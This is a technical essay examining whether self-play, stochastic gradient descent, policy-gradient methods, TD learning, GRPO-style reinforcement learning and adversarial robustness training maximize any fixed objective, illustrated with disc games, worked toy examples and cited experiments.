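The additive split is too strict because it requires f to account for the size of every win, whereas an optimization principle concerns only who wins. Balduzzi and colleagues define a looser class, monotonic games, in which the payoff is an increasing function of f(v) − f(w). The Elo system for rating chess players assumes a game of this kind, in which v beats w with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where d is v's rating minus w's and α is a positive constant. Every opponent then pushes a learner in the same direction, but with different strength. If α is 1, the learning signal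 from an opponent 5 points weaker is about 1/38 as large as the signal from an equal opponent. The incumbent therefore affects how fast the learner improves in self-play, but not how candidates are ranked.

These results require the two players to have the same role. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (Vadori, Savani and colleagues, 2022) extends the split to all two-player games by replacing f(v) − f(w) with the sum of a function of one player's choice and a function of the other's. If a game consists only of such sums, neither player's choice affects which choice is best for the other.

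### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple example, the disc game, to show how cycles arise. Each player is a point on a disc around the origin, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and v's payoff against w is

p(v,w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

A player beats every opponent that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The player's distance from the origin affects how much it wins or loses by, but not which opponents it beats.

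Suppose first that only the upper half of the disc is available, so v₂ and w₂ are always positive. Dividing the payoff by v₂w₂ then gives v₁/v₂ − w₁/w₂, which has the same sign as the payoff. The player with the higher ratio always wins, so v₁/v₂ is an optimization principle. For example, (1, 1) beats (0, 1), which beats (−1, 1), and (1, 1) also beats (−1, 1).

If the players can surround the origin, the same formula produces rock-paper-scissors. With rock at (1, 0), scissors at (0, 1) and paper at (−1, −1), rock's payoff against scissors is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. Scissors also beats paper by 1, and paper beats rock by 1. According to a general rule from Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, a single disc game is transitive if the origin is outside the smallest convex shape that contains all the players.

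Lechon-Alonso and colleagues also connect self-play to adaptive dynamics, the branch of evolutionary theory that follows a population through a series of small successful mutations. The population's trait moves in the direction that most improves a mutant's payoff against the current type, adjusted by a matrix that represents which mutations are available. A trait that rarely mutates therefore changes slowly, even if changing it would greatly improve the payoff. Self-play follows the same equations as the special case of adaptive dynamics without this adjustment.

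In the disc game, the self-play update at (w₁, w₂) is (w₂, −w₁), which is at right angles to the line from the origin. Its Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the update fails the gradient test everywhere. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solve the equation and find that the player moves clockwise in a circle. In the upper half of the disc, w₁/w₂ rises until the player reaches the edge of the allowed region. In the whole disc, the player returns to its starting point, so no function can keep rising along its path.

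The following table compares these cases, assuming very small steps.

| Setup | Ranking test | Gradient test | Climbing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective, plain gradient steps | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Café that uses the incumbent's queue | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Self-play in the upper half of the disc | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Self-play in the whole disc | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The gradient test gives the wrong answer in both middle rows if we use it to look for an optimization principle. It can't distinguish half the disc from the whole disc, because the update formula is the same in both. The climbing test can also mislead when steps are a realistic size. If each step in the disc game is a tenth of the update, the path spirals outward instead of circling, and ends each turn about 37% further from the origin. This distance then rises with every update until the player reaches the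 rim, even though it doesn't affect who beats whom.

The circle also depends on training the two coordinates directly. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues warn that the same disc game can produce different paths if the player is, for example, a neural network whose weights determine the coordinates. The ranking test's results don't depend on this choice, because relabelling the players doesn't change who beats whom.

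### Why the rank of the payoff matrix is not enough

A natural measure of a game's dimension is the rank of its payoff matrix, which is the number of independent rows. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the players' interactions in a game of rank r can be represented in r dimensions. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that almost any symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, each with its own pair of coordinates, though the sum may be infinite. The rank is twice the number of disc games, and an opponent affects a player's payoff only through these coordinates. If the coordinates are smooth functions of the parameters, the rank is an upper limit on the feedback dimension.

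Lechon-Alonso and colleagues generated 800 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but both do better if both cooperate. The payoff for each pair of strategies reflected how likely one was to take over a small population that began as an equal mix of both. One disc game explained 90% of the variation in payoffs, so two numbers capture most of an opponent's effect. The next two disc games explained 6% and 2%. The first disc still contains a cycle of seven strategies, in which each has an advantage over the next.

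But the rank can exceed the feedback dimension. The three players in the upper half of the disc have a payoff matrix of rank 2, and so do rock, paper and scissors. In the upper half, the scalar w₁/w₂ determines which candidates beat an opponent. In the whole disc, we need the opponent's direction from the origin, and any single number that identifies this direction must jump somewhere around the circle. The feedback dimension is therefore one in the half disc and two in the whole disc, although the payoff formula is the same.

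The rank of the payoff matrix can also be arbitrarily large when a single score determines the winner of every contest. If four players are ordered by strength and the stronger always wins by exactly 1, the matrix has rank 4. With 100 such players, it has rank 100.

A long cycle doesn't require a high rank either. Balduzzi and colleagues give the rank for a cycle of n players as n − 2 if n is even and n − 1 if n is odd, but they assume that players who aren't neighbours in the cycle tie. Forty players spaced evenly around a disc form a cycle of 40, and their payoff matrix has rank 2.

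These examples suggest that we should ignore the size of the payoffs. Vadori and Savani (2023) do this in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* with ordinal potentials, which are scores that only rank the players. They proved that a finite game without ties is transitive if and only if we can score the players so that the one with the higher score always wins. This is the finite version of an optimization principle for such games.

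Vadori and Savani's definition of a transitive game concerns only wins, not ties, so it allows a weak rock-paper-scissors cycle. Such a cycle rules out an optimization principle. We can still find scores that put every winner above the loser, but they can't also give both sides of every tie the same score.

Even when the right scores exist, a standard rating may get them wrong. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, Elo puts B above A because B wins more games. Vadori and Savani fix this by compressing the winning margins until they are nearly equal before calculating the ratings. The ratings then depend mainly on how many opponents a player beats, which gives the correct order in a transitive game without ties.

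They also use the sign-rank, which is the lowest rank of any antisymmetric matrix with the same pattern of wins, losses and ties. If the stronger of two players always wins by 1, we can replace these margins with the differences between the players' places in the order. This keeps the same winners and reduces the rank to 2, however many players there are. Every transitive game without ties has a sign-rank of 2. Rock-paper-scissors does too, so we can't use the sign-rank to tell whether an optimization principle exists either. A game is transitive exactly when we can represent its wins and losses by a disc game in which every player has a second coordinate of 1, which puts all the players on a line that misses the origin.

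Vadori and Savani tested their method on tables of 50 to 100 players from nine games, including small versions of Go and poker. Elo ratings correctly predicted who would beat whom in 71% to 93% of pairs, depending on the game. The new method, which uses several disc games rather than one score, was right in 95% to 99% of pairs. Cycles don't explain all of Elo's errors, since Elo can also misorder players in a transitive game. But most of the tables contained a cycle through every player, so they had no optimization principle and no single score could predict all their contests, even though Elo predicted most of them.

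In a sample of 20 players from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, Vadori and Savani found seven players with a clear order at the top, then a cycle of 12 players, and one player that lost to everyone. An ordinal score can separate the 20 players into nine levels, but it can't rank the 12 in the cycle against each other.

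## Do fixed losses and fixed rewards give an optimization principle?

Ordinary supervised learning can't produce a cycle like the one among the StarCraft players, because no opponent affects a model's score. The loss L(θ) is the average error that a model with parameters θ makes on a fixed set of examples, so −L is an optimization principle, like any other fixed objective.

Large networks can often reach almost the same loss in many different ways, and −L doesn't distinguish between models with the same loss. Those models may still give different answers on new photographs. Which one training produces depends on factors outside L, such as noise in the updates and the choice of optimizer.

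### Gradient noise

Computing the exact gradient of L requires a pass through all the examples, so engineers usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Averaged over batches, the estimates equal the gradient of L, but a step that lowers the loss on one batch may raise L. Like the weather in the biological models, the batch fluctuates and affects which candidate does better, but it doesn't respond to the incumbent.

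If the step size stays constant, the noise may persist. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD as first moving toward an optimum and then bouncing around it. Over a long run, the share of time the parameters spend in each region settles into a stationary distribution. One might expect them to spend most of their time where L is lowest, and to wander there in no particular direction.

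In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) argued that both expectations can fail. They defined a potential Φ that is low wherever the parameters spend a lot of time. If the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction), Φ has the same shape as the loss L. Otherwise, SGD can favour low values of a Φ that differs from L, and its most likely paths can be closed loops.

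An invented example shows how a loop can arise. Let the loss be (x² + 3y²)/2, which has its only minimum at the origin and pulls y back three times as fast as x. Suppose the noise tends to push x and y in the same direction. After a push to (1, 1), y has fallen to an eighth by the time x has halved, so the path drops towards the x-axis before it reaches the origin. After a push to (−1, −1), the path rises towards the x-axis, so it also turns clockwise. Pushes to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) produce anticlockwise paths. Isotropic noise would produce enough of these to cancel the clockwise ones, but this noise produces too few, so the parameters keep circulating clockwise even though the average step always points downhill.

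The ranking claim still holds, because −L ranks any two models by how well they do on the full set of examples. The endpoint claim is harder to defend, because the process has no endpoint and the noise helps determine where it spends its time.

Chaudhari and Soatto relied on simplifying assumptions and tested their theory on small networks, but later work has kept the general picture. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes noise that changes with the parameters and is much stronger in some directions, roughly those in which the loss curves most sharply. It treats training as having steady currents rather than coming to rest. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyzes a landscape with one flat valley and one sharp valley. This kind of noise acts like a correction to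 the loss that lowers the flat valley and raises the sharp one, so SGD spends more time in the flat valley than it would with isotropic noise.

The noise can also vanish, because when a model fits every example exactly, the gradient is zero on every batch and SGD stops. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds this in a simple kind of network that learns to imitate a fixed matrix. When the labels had no errors, the quantity the paper tracked ended on a single value, as it does under noiseless gradient descent. With random errors in the labels, the final values were spread out, although the paper conjectures that they too would settle on one value in the very long run. How much the noise matters therefore depends partly on whether the network can fit its data perfectly.

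### The optimizer and weight decay

Even without noise, the optimizer can determine which solution training reaches when several have the same loss. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (a + 2b − 5)². Every pair with a + 2b = 5 has a loss of zero. Starting from (0, 0), plain gradient descent changes b twice as much as a, so it ends at (1, 2). Adam, a popular optimizer, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so it changes both weights equally and ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Both models have zero loss, but on a new input that involves only a, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts about 1.67.

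Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With plain SGD, this is the same as adding λ|θ|²/2 to the loss, where |θ|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of the decay. The optimization principle is then −(L + λ|θ|²/2), which would break the tie in the example above in favour of solutions close to (1, 2).

For some networks, though, that function has no maximum. Many networks rescale their internal signals so that doubling all the relevant weights leaves the outputs unchanged. In a fully scale-invariant network, halving the weights doesn't affect L but reduces λ|θ|²/2, so shrinking the weights always improves the total. Training nevertheless settles at weights of a definite size. Since changing the length of the weight vector doesn't change L, the gradient is at right angles to the vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem every gradient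 step of finite size lengthens it. Weight decay shortens it, and the length settles where the two effects balance. The size of a step relative to the weights then depends only on the learning rate multiplied by λ. The engineers' choice of learning rate therefore helps determine the final model, which can't be explained as a minimum of the written loss.

Some tools from physics work well on these networks. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) derives stationary distributions for them, assuming isotropic noise. According to *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026), a relation that Sadrtdinov and colleagues first derived from the ideal gas held to within about 3% for the image classifier ResNet-18. But the same paper derives that relation from the scale symmetry alone, without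 assuming that the weights follow the distribution of a gas at equilibrium, so the close fit is poor evidence that training minimizes a hidden potential.

### A policy that changes its own data

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a robot that learns to open a door starts to see the next room. This change alone is not the kind of environmental feedback that can rule out an optimization principle, although it looks similar.

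The expected return J(θ) is the average total reward that a policy with parameters θ earns in an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. If the rules of the task and the reward function are fixed, J(θ) depends only on θ, because it already includes the policy's effect on the states it reaches. J is therefore an optimization principle, just as the café has one when it tries out each forecast. This no longer holds if engineers keep retraining the reward function on the policy's outputs.

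Scoring each candidate on its own states matters. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) uses a task with two steps. In the first state, the policy continues to the second with probability p₁ and otherwise quits. In the second state, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂ and otherwise gets nothing. The expected return is p₁p₂, so policies with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) tie at 0.09.

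Suppose engineers score candidates on the incumbent's data and don't correct for the change in states. (Nota and Thomas don't make this comparison, but their task suits it.) When the incumbent is (0.9, 0.1), 90% of its episodes reach the second state, where it usually fails to collect. Raising p₂ by 0.8 appears to add 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the return. Lowering p₁ by 0.8 appears to lose only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, because the incumbent gains so little from continuing, so (0.1, 0.9) seems better by 0.64. When (0.1, 0.9) is the incumbent, (0.9, 0.1) seems better by the same amount. Each policy can invade the other, so scoring on the incumbent's states removes the optimization principle.

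Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a very popular algorithm, reuses data in this way. It collects a batch of the current policy's experience and takes many steps on it before collecting more. But it limits how much a candidate can gain by changing the probability of an action, which discourages jumps as large as the one from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted expected return as a landscape for 27 standard tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. They estimated the gradient from a million steps of experience, moved the parameters in that direction, and measured the return along the way. In many tasks, the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then fell sharply. A2C, an algorithm without a limit like PPO's, often went over these cliffs, while PPO avoided them. J ranks the policies on both sides of a cliff correctly,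 but training takes each step without checking that J has gone up.

### A missing discount factor

It is hard to tell how an action affects rewards far in the future, so most algorithms multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting an episode's rewards from its first step and adding them up gives the discounted return Jγ. This is also a fixed function of θ, so it is an optimization principle too, though it may rank policies differently from J. For example, Nota and Thomas describe a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. The later reward is better for J, but with γ = 0.5 it is discounted to 0.5, which is less than the immediate reward.

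The gradient of Jγ uses the discount twice. For an action at step t, it discounts later rewards by their distance from step t, then multiplies the whole contribution by γᵗ because the action came t steps into the episode. Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that all of them omit the factor γᵗ. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms mentioned the omission.

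Their two-step task shows the effect. Let p₁ = σ(θ₁) and p₂ = σ(θ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and σ′ is its slope. Without the second discount, the average update to (θ₁, θ₂) is

(γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)).

The gradient of Jγ has a factor of γ in both components, the gradient of J has it in neither, and the update has it only in the first. With γ = 0.9 and both parameters at zero, the gradient of Jγ is (0.1125, 0.1125), the gradient of J is (0.125, 0.125), and the update is (0.1125, 0.125).

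To apply the gradient test, we compare how each parameter affects the update to the other. The update to θ₂ changes with θ₁ at the rate σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), while the update to θ₁ changes with θ₂ at γ times that rate. The difference is (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). If γ is less than 1, this is positive everywhere, so no function has this update as its gradient, even in a small region.

But some functions still rise. The update equals σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) multiplied by the gradient of

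W = γ ln σ(θ₁) + ln σ(θ₂),

as we can check by differentiating W. The multiplier is positive, so W rises along every small step. J and Jγ rise too, because the update increases both probabilities. This means that the climbing test can't tell us which function the process maximizes. With γ = 0.5, W ranks the policy (0.25, 0.5) above (0.5, 0.3), whereas J ranks them the other way round, with returns of 0.125 and 0.15.

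Nota and Thomas also give an example with a much worse outcome. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second state, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, and action 2 earns 2 but leads to a reward of −100. Always choosing action 1 earns the best first reward and the best possible total, 99. With γ set to 0, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. The first state then contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The sum is negative, so p falls towards 0 and the total return falls towards −99. Including the second discount would have removed the second state's contribution and sent p towards 1.

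This harmful update is the slope of −2p, so it passes the gradient test, as any smooth update to a single parameter does. It still leads to the worst policy, whereas in the two-step task an update improves the policy without being a gradient. Performance depends on which functions the update increases, and the gradient test doesn't identify them.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist with γ at 0.99 or higher if the episodes are long enough. The shared parameter is also plausible, since a neural network uses the same weights in every state. Their October 2026 revision specifies that the result covers the exact average update, summed over an episode and computed from the current policy's own experience. The result doesn't rule out that PPO follows a gradient on each fixed batch, because the data stay the same while the policy changes.

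Omitting the second discount has worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) gives a partial answer by treating the update as the gradient of the undiscounted return J plus an error, and proving that the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-step task with γ = 0.9, the error is 0.0125 in one component and zero in the other. If γ rises to 1 quickly enough as the steps shrink, training has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on J, though these don't include finding the best policy overall. But the constant can be large, since it grows with the number of states and the size of the rewards. In the example that ends at the worst policy, the gradient of J is 198p(1 − p) and the error is −200p(1 − p), so the update is −2p(1 − p), which has the opposite sign to the gradient.

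### Learning from one's own predictions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also learn to predict the return from each state. TD(0), a standard temporal-difference learning method, moves the prediction for a state towards a target, which is the next reward plus γ times the current prediction for the next state. The incumbent's predictions therefore help set the target for the candidate.

Suppose a task has one state, which pays 1 at every step forever, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The correct prediction is 10. If the current prediction is 0, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so a candidate prediction of 9 misses by 8, while the current one misses by 1. If the current prediction is 9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so a candidate prediction of 0 misses by 9.1, while the current one misses by 0.1. Whichever prediction is current scores better, even though 9 is much closer to the truth,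 so this way of scoring predictions has no optimization principle. Small steps toward the target still converge to 10, because the target always lies between the current prediction and 10.

With more states, TD(0) can fail the gradient test as well. If A always leads to B, B to C and C back to A, the update for A depends on the prediction for B, but the update for B doesn't depend on the prediction for A. The total squared distance from the correct predictions still falls, but we can only write down that distance once we know those predictions. Similarly, biologists can always construct a function that peaks at an evolutionary outcome they have already calculated.

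TD(0) also converges beyond these small cases. Nota and Thomas cite a proof that it converges for a discounted task with finitely many states if the predictions are linear in the parameters and the data come from the policy that the predictions describe. The final predictions may not be the best available, but the proof bounds their error by a multiple of the smallest error the model could achieve. With nonlinear models such as neural networks, TD(0) can diverge.

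### Rewards from an automatic checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model works on problems whose answers a program can check, for instance by comparing a final number or running tests on code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the workhorse of this training. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

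Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the average update would be proportional to the gradient of p, and training would do gradient ascent on the average success rate. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so in a large group the division multiplies the prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). That factor is the derivative of 2·arcsin√p, so GRPO does gradient ascent on the sum of 2·arcsin√p over prompts, as Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

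Davis and Recht derive similar functions for other algorithms. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, does gradient ascent on the sum of p. A version of rejection sampling that trains only on the correct answers and averages over them does gradient ascent on something close to the sum of ln p. These functions all increase with p, so they rank policies the same way when there is only one prompt, but they can rank them differently when there are several. The table shows an example with two invented policies and two prompts.

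| Sum over the two prompts | Policy A: success rates 0.5 and 0.02 | Policy B: success rates 0.3 and 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 2·arcsin√p (GRPO) | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| ln p (rejection sampling) | −4.61 | −3.73 |

REINFORCE and GRPO favour A, but rejection sampling favours B, because going from 2% to 8% quadruples the success rate on the hard prompt. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. They also note that answering every prompt correctly would maximize all of them, so the choice wouldn't affect the final result if the model could learn to do that and training found the global maximum.

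The choice can still affect what a model learns within a limited training run. GRPO gives a prompt the model solves 5% of the time a weight of 4.6, compared with 2 for a prompt it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter, for 150 steps. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division. The difference may be small in a real model early in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model for 80 steps and found that such choices mattered little.

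Real groups are also small. With 8 answers to a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, about two thirds of the groups contain no correct answer and produce no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update is then 54% as large as the formula for big groups predicts. GRPO still climbs a function, but the function depends on the group size. Davis and Recht derive the exact function for every group size, and each one rises with p. Hard prompts also have noisier updates. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when a prompt's rewards hardly vary, dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the noise.

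### When the weights stay frozen

GRPO's weights come from the policy that generated the answers. If engineers take several steps on the same answers, the weights stay fixed while the policy changes. This doesn't affect the direction of the first small step, but it changes how larger steps compare.

With frozen weights there is no optimization principle, because policies A and B each beat the other. If A is the incumbent, the weights are 2 for the easier prompt and about 7.1 for the harder one. Switching to B lowers the first success rate by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.06, so B appears to gain −0.40 + 0.43 = 0.03. If B is the incumbent, the weights are about 2.2 and 3.7, and A appears to gain 0.44 − 0.22 = 0.22. Yet the sum of 2·arcsin√p ranks A higher. The weight of 7.1 is right for a tiny improvement on the hard prompt, but it overstates the value of raising the success rate to 8%. With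 the weight frozen, that increase counts as a gain of 0.43, while 2·arcsin√p rises by only 0.29.

In practice, GRPO has the same kind of clipping as PPO and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives this as the standard form. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the penalty gets the same prompt-dependent weight as the reward only if engineers subtract it from the reward before the division, rather than adding it afterwards.

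The penalty doesn't guarantee that training converges. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes the case where each round uses frozen weights and continues until it finds the best policy under a penalty of strength β. If the previous round's success rate was p, the new odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))), ignoring a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation.

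Suppose the reference model solves a prompt 0.1% of the time and β is 4, values chosen to make the effect easy to see. When the formula is repeated, the success rate eventually alternates between about 0.17% and 29%. The weight at 0.17% is so large that the policy moves far from the reference model, but it is much smaller at 29%, so the penalty pulls the policy back. This is like the café that always uses the latest queue as its next forecast. If engineers instead recalculated the weight after every small step, the success rate would rise from 0.1% and settle at about 1.1%.

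### Choosing prompts by the current policy

When a group of answers to a prompt is all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the computation is wasted. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, for a model with Llama-3.1-8B's success rates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The current policy then affects which prompts contribute to the update.

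This particular filter is harmless to the objective because the discarded groups wouldn't have changed the parameters. Replacing them makes the average update longer without changing its direction. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result that includes this one. If the chance of using a prompt depends only on the policy's current success rate p on that prompt, the average update follows the gradient of a sum over prompts of a new function of p. By the chain rule, the new function's slope is the old slope multiplied by the chance of using the prompt.

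The new function may not be what the engineers want. If they keep only prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, the function is flat outside that range, so training does nothing to prevent a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. Larger steps can again produce mutual invasion. Suppose the incumbent has success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on two prompts, and we score candidates by their total success rate on the prompts that the incumbent's filter keeps. The filter drops the first prompt, so a candidate with rates of 0.5 and 0.6 scores higher than the incumbent. When that candidate becomes the incumbent, the filter keeps both prompts, and the original policy scores higher, 1.4 to 1.1.

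The chain-rule argument also fails if the chance of using a prompt depends on success rates on other prompts. Okonkwo and colleagues' own method sets a target success rate and adjusts it according to how many useful groups it expects from the whole pool of prompts. Each target gives a different function to maximize, so the function changes as the policy improves.

The gradient test is also harder to apply when a training method has memory. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) tests a method that chooses prompts using a running estimate of how much each prompt's rewards vary. The estimates lag behind the policy because measuring every prompt at every step would take too much computation. Two runs could therefore reach the same parameters with different estimates, and so have different average updates. Before applying the gradient test, we would have to include the running estimates in the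 state of the training process, along with the parameters.

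## Does adversarial training maximize anything?

Adversarial training adds an opponent designed to make the model fail, whereas GRPO's weights and prompt filters change with the policy but aren't designed to defeat it. The name refers to two procedures. In robust training, engineers recompute the most damaging change to each input for every version of the model, so the worst-case loss is a fixed function of the parameters. In a generative adversarial network, two networks learn at the same time, and whether either one minimizes a function of its own parameters depends on how fast the other learns.

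### The worst-case loss

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may get it wrong after changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on the worst such change. For a photograph x with label y, an attacker may add any perturbation δ from a fixed set S, such as all those that change no pixel by more than ε. Training should then minimize

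ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The worst perturbation depends on θ, so the environment differs from model to model. The maximum in the formula is computed separately for each candidate, just as the café tries out each forecast for a day. If the data, the loss and S are fixed, ρ assigns one number to each model, and −ρ is an optimization principle.

Danskin's theorem, a relative of the envelope theorem in economics, allows gradient descent on ρ without calculating how the worst attack shifts as θ changes. If a single perturbation δ* is the worst one, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of L with δ* held fixed. Engineers can therefore attack the current model, freeze the altered photographs and take an ordinary gradient step on them.

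To see why, suppose that θ and δ are single numbers and L = 2θδ − δ². The worst attack is δ = θ, and the worst-case loss is θ², with slope 2θ. If we freeze δ, the slope of L in θ is 2δ, which is also 2θ at the worst attack. The slopes match because L is flat in δ at its peak, so a small shift in the attack barely changes the loss. But a large step in θ can lower the loss against the frozen attack while raising the worst-case loss. With the attack frozen at δ = 1, the loss is 2θ − 1, which keeps falling as θ drops below zero, while the worst-case loss θ² starts to rise.

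Freezing the attack for too long can remove the optimization principle. Suppose there are only two possible attacks. Classifier A has a loss of 1 under attack 1 and 0 under attack 2, B has the reverse, and C has a loss of 0.6 under both. C has the lowest worst-case loss. But if engineers score candidates on the attack that is worst for the current classifier, B replaces A, A replaces B, and A or B replaces C. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) proves that training by alternating best responses may fail to converge even for a simple linear classifier, although the game it studies has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier.

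When several attacks tie for the highest loss, a gradient step against one of them can raise the worst-case loss, even if the step is small. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against any one of the worst attacks lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. A simpler one, made up here, has two parameters, a and b, and two attacks with losses 1 + 2a + b and 1 − a + b. Both losses are 1 when a and b are zero. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first loss moves the parameters to (−0.2, −0.1), which lowers that loss to 0.5 but raises the other to 1.1. The worst-case loss rises at any step size, although lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

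So −ρ can rank every model correctly while training steps to a worse one. Latorre and colleagues propose looking for a direction that works against all the worst attacks. Their method computes the gradient at several attacks and searches for the best combination of those gradients. In a test on the image collection CIFAR-10, they found that it gained robustness faster early in training. They also report that the usual method still does better on networks with two very common components, and that current theory can't explain why. The flaw in the corollary is real, but it may not be what limits robust training in practice.

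### Weak and reused attacks

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so engineers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss at the original photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. PGD can stop at a local maximum, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several photographs, the final losses were very similar. This suggests that PGD usually gets close to the highest loss that a gradient-based attack can find.

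FGSM was a poor substitute in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained against FGSM classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The same architecture trained against PGD classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. These 2017 results illustrate a general problem. If the attack is a fixed recipe A(θ), the loss L(θ, A(θ)) is a fixed function of the parameters, so it still ranks the models. But it isn't the worst-case loss, and a network can lower it either by becoming robust or by making the recipe worse at finding adversarial examples.

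The failure can be sudden. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network trained against FGSM on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply in accuracy under PGD around the 13th pass through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped. *Fast is better than free* (2020) found that accuracy under PGD can fall to zero even on the training images, and that checking PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping early can partly rescue such runs. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the main cause is that the network becomes highly non-linear near each image, so the gradient at the original image no longer points to a damaging attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several remedies but says the mechanism is still not adequately explained.

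A weak attack also makes it invalid to hold the attack fixed when computing the gradient. In the example with L = 2θδ − δ², an attack stuck at δ = 0 gives a slope of zero for every θ, so training stops even though the worst-case loss is θ². *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same kind of failure. More generally, changing θ also changes the attack A(θ), and the effect of that change on the loss disappears only at a true maximum. An update that ignores this effect needn't be the gradient of L(θ, A(θ)) or of any other function.

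An attacker that maximizes its loss exactly can still miss perturbations that cause mistakes. We usually want to know how often an attack causes a mistake, but this count jumps as the parameters change, so engineers use a smooth loss instead, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows how this loss can lead the attacker to the wrong perturbation. In an example with ten labels, using numbers chosen here to fit the paper's argument, one perturbation leaves the correct label at 11% and every other label at 10% or less, so the model is still right, but its cross-entropy is 2.2. Another leaves the correct label at 49% and a wrong one at 51%, so the model is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.7. An attacker that maximizes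 cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second causes a mistake.

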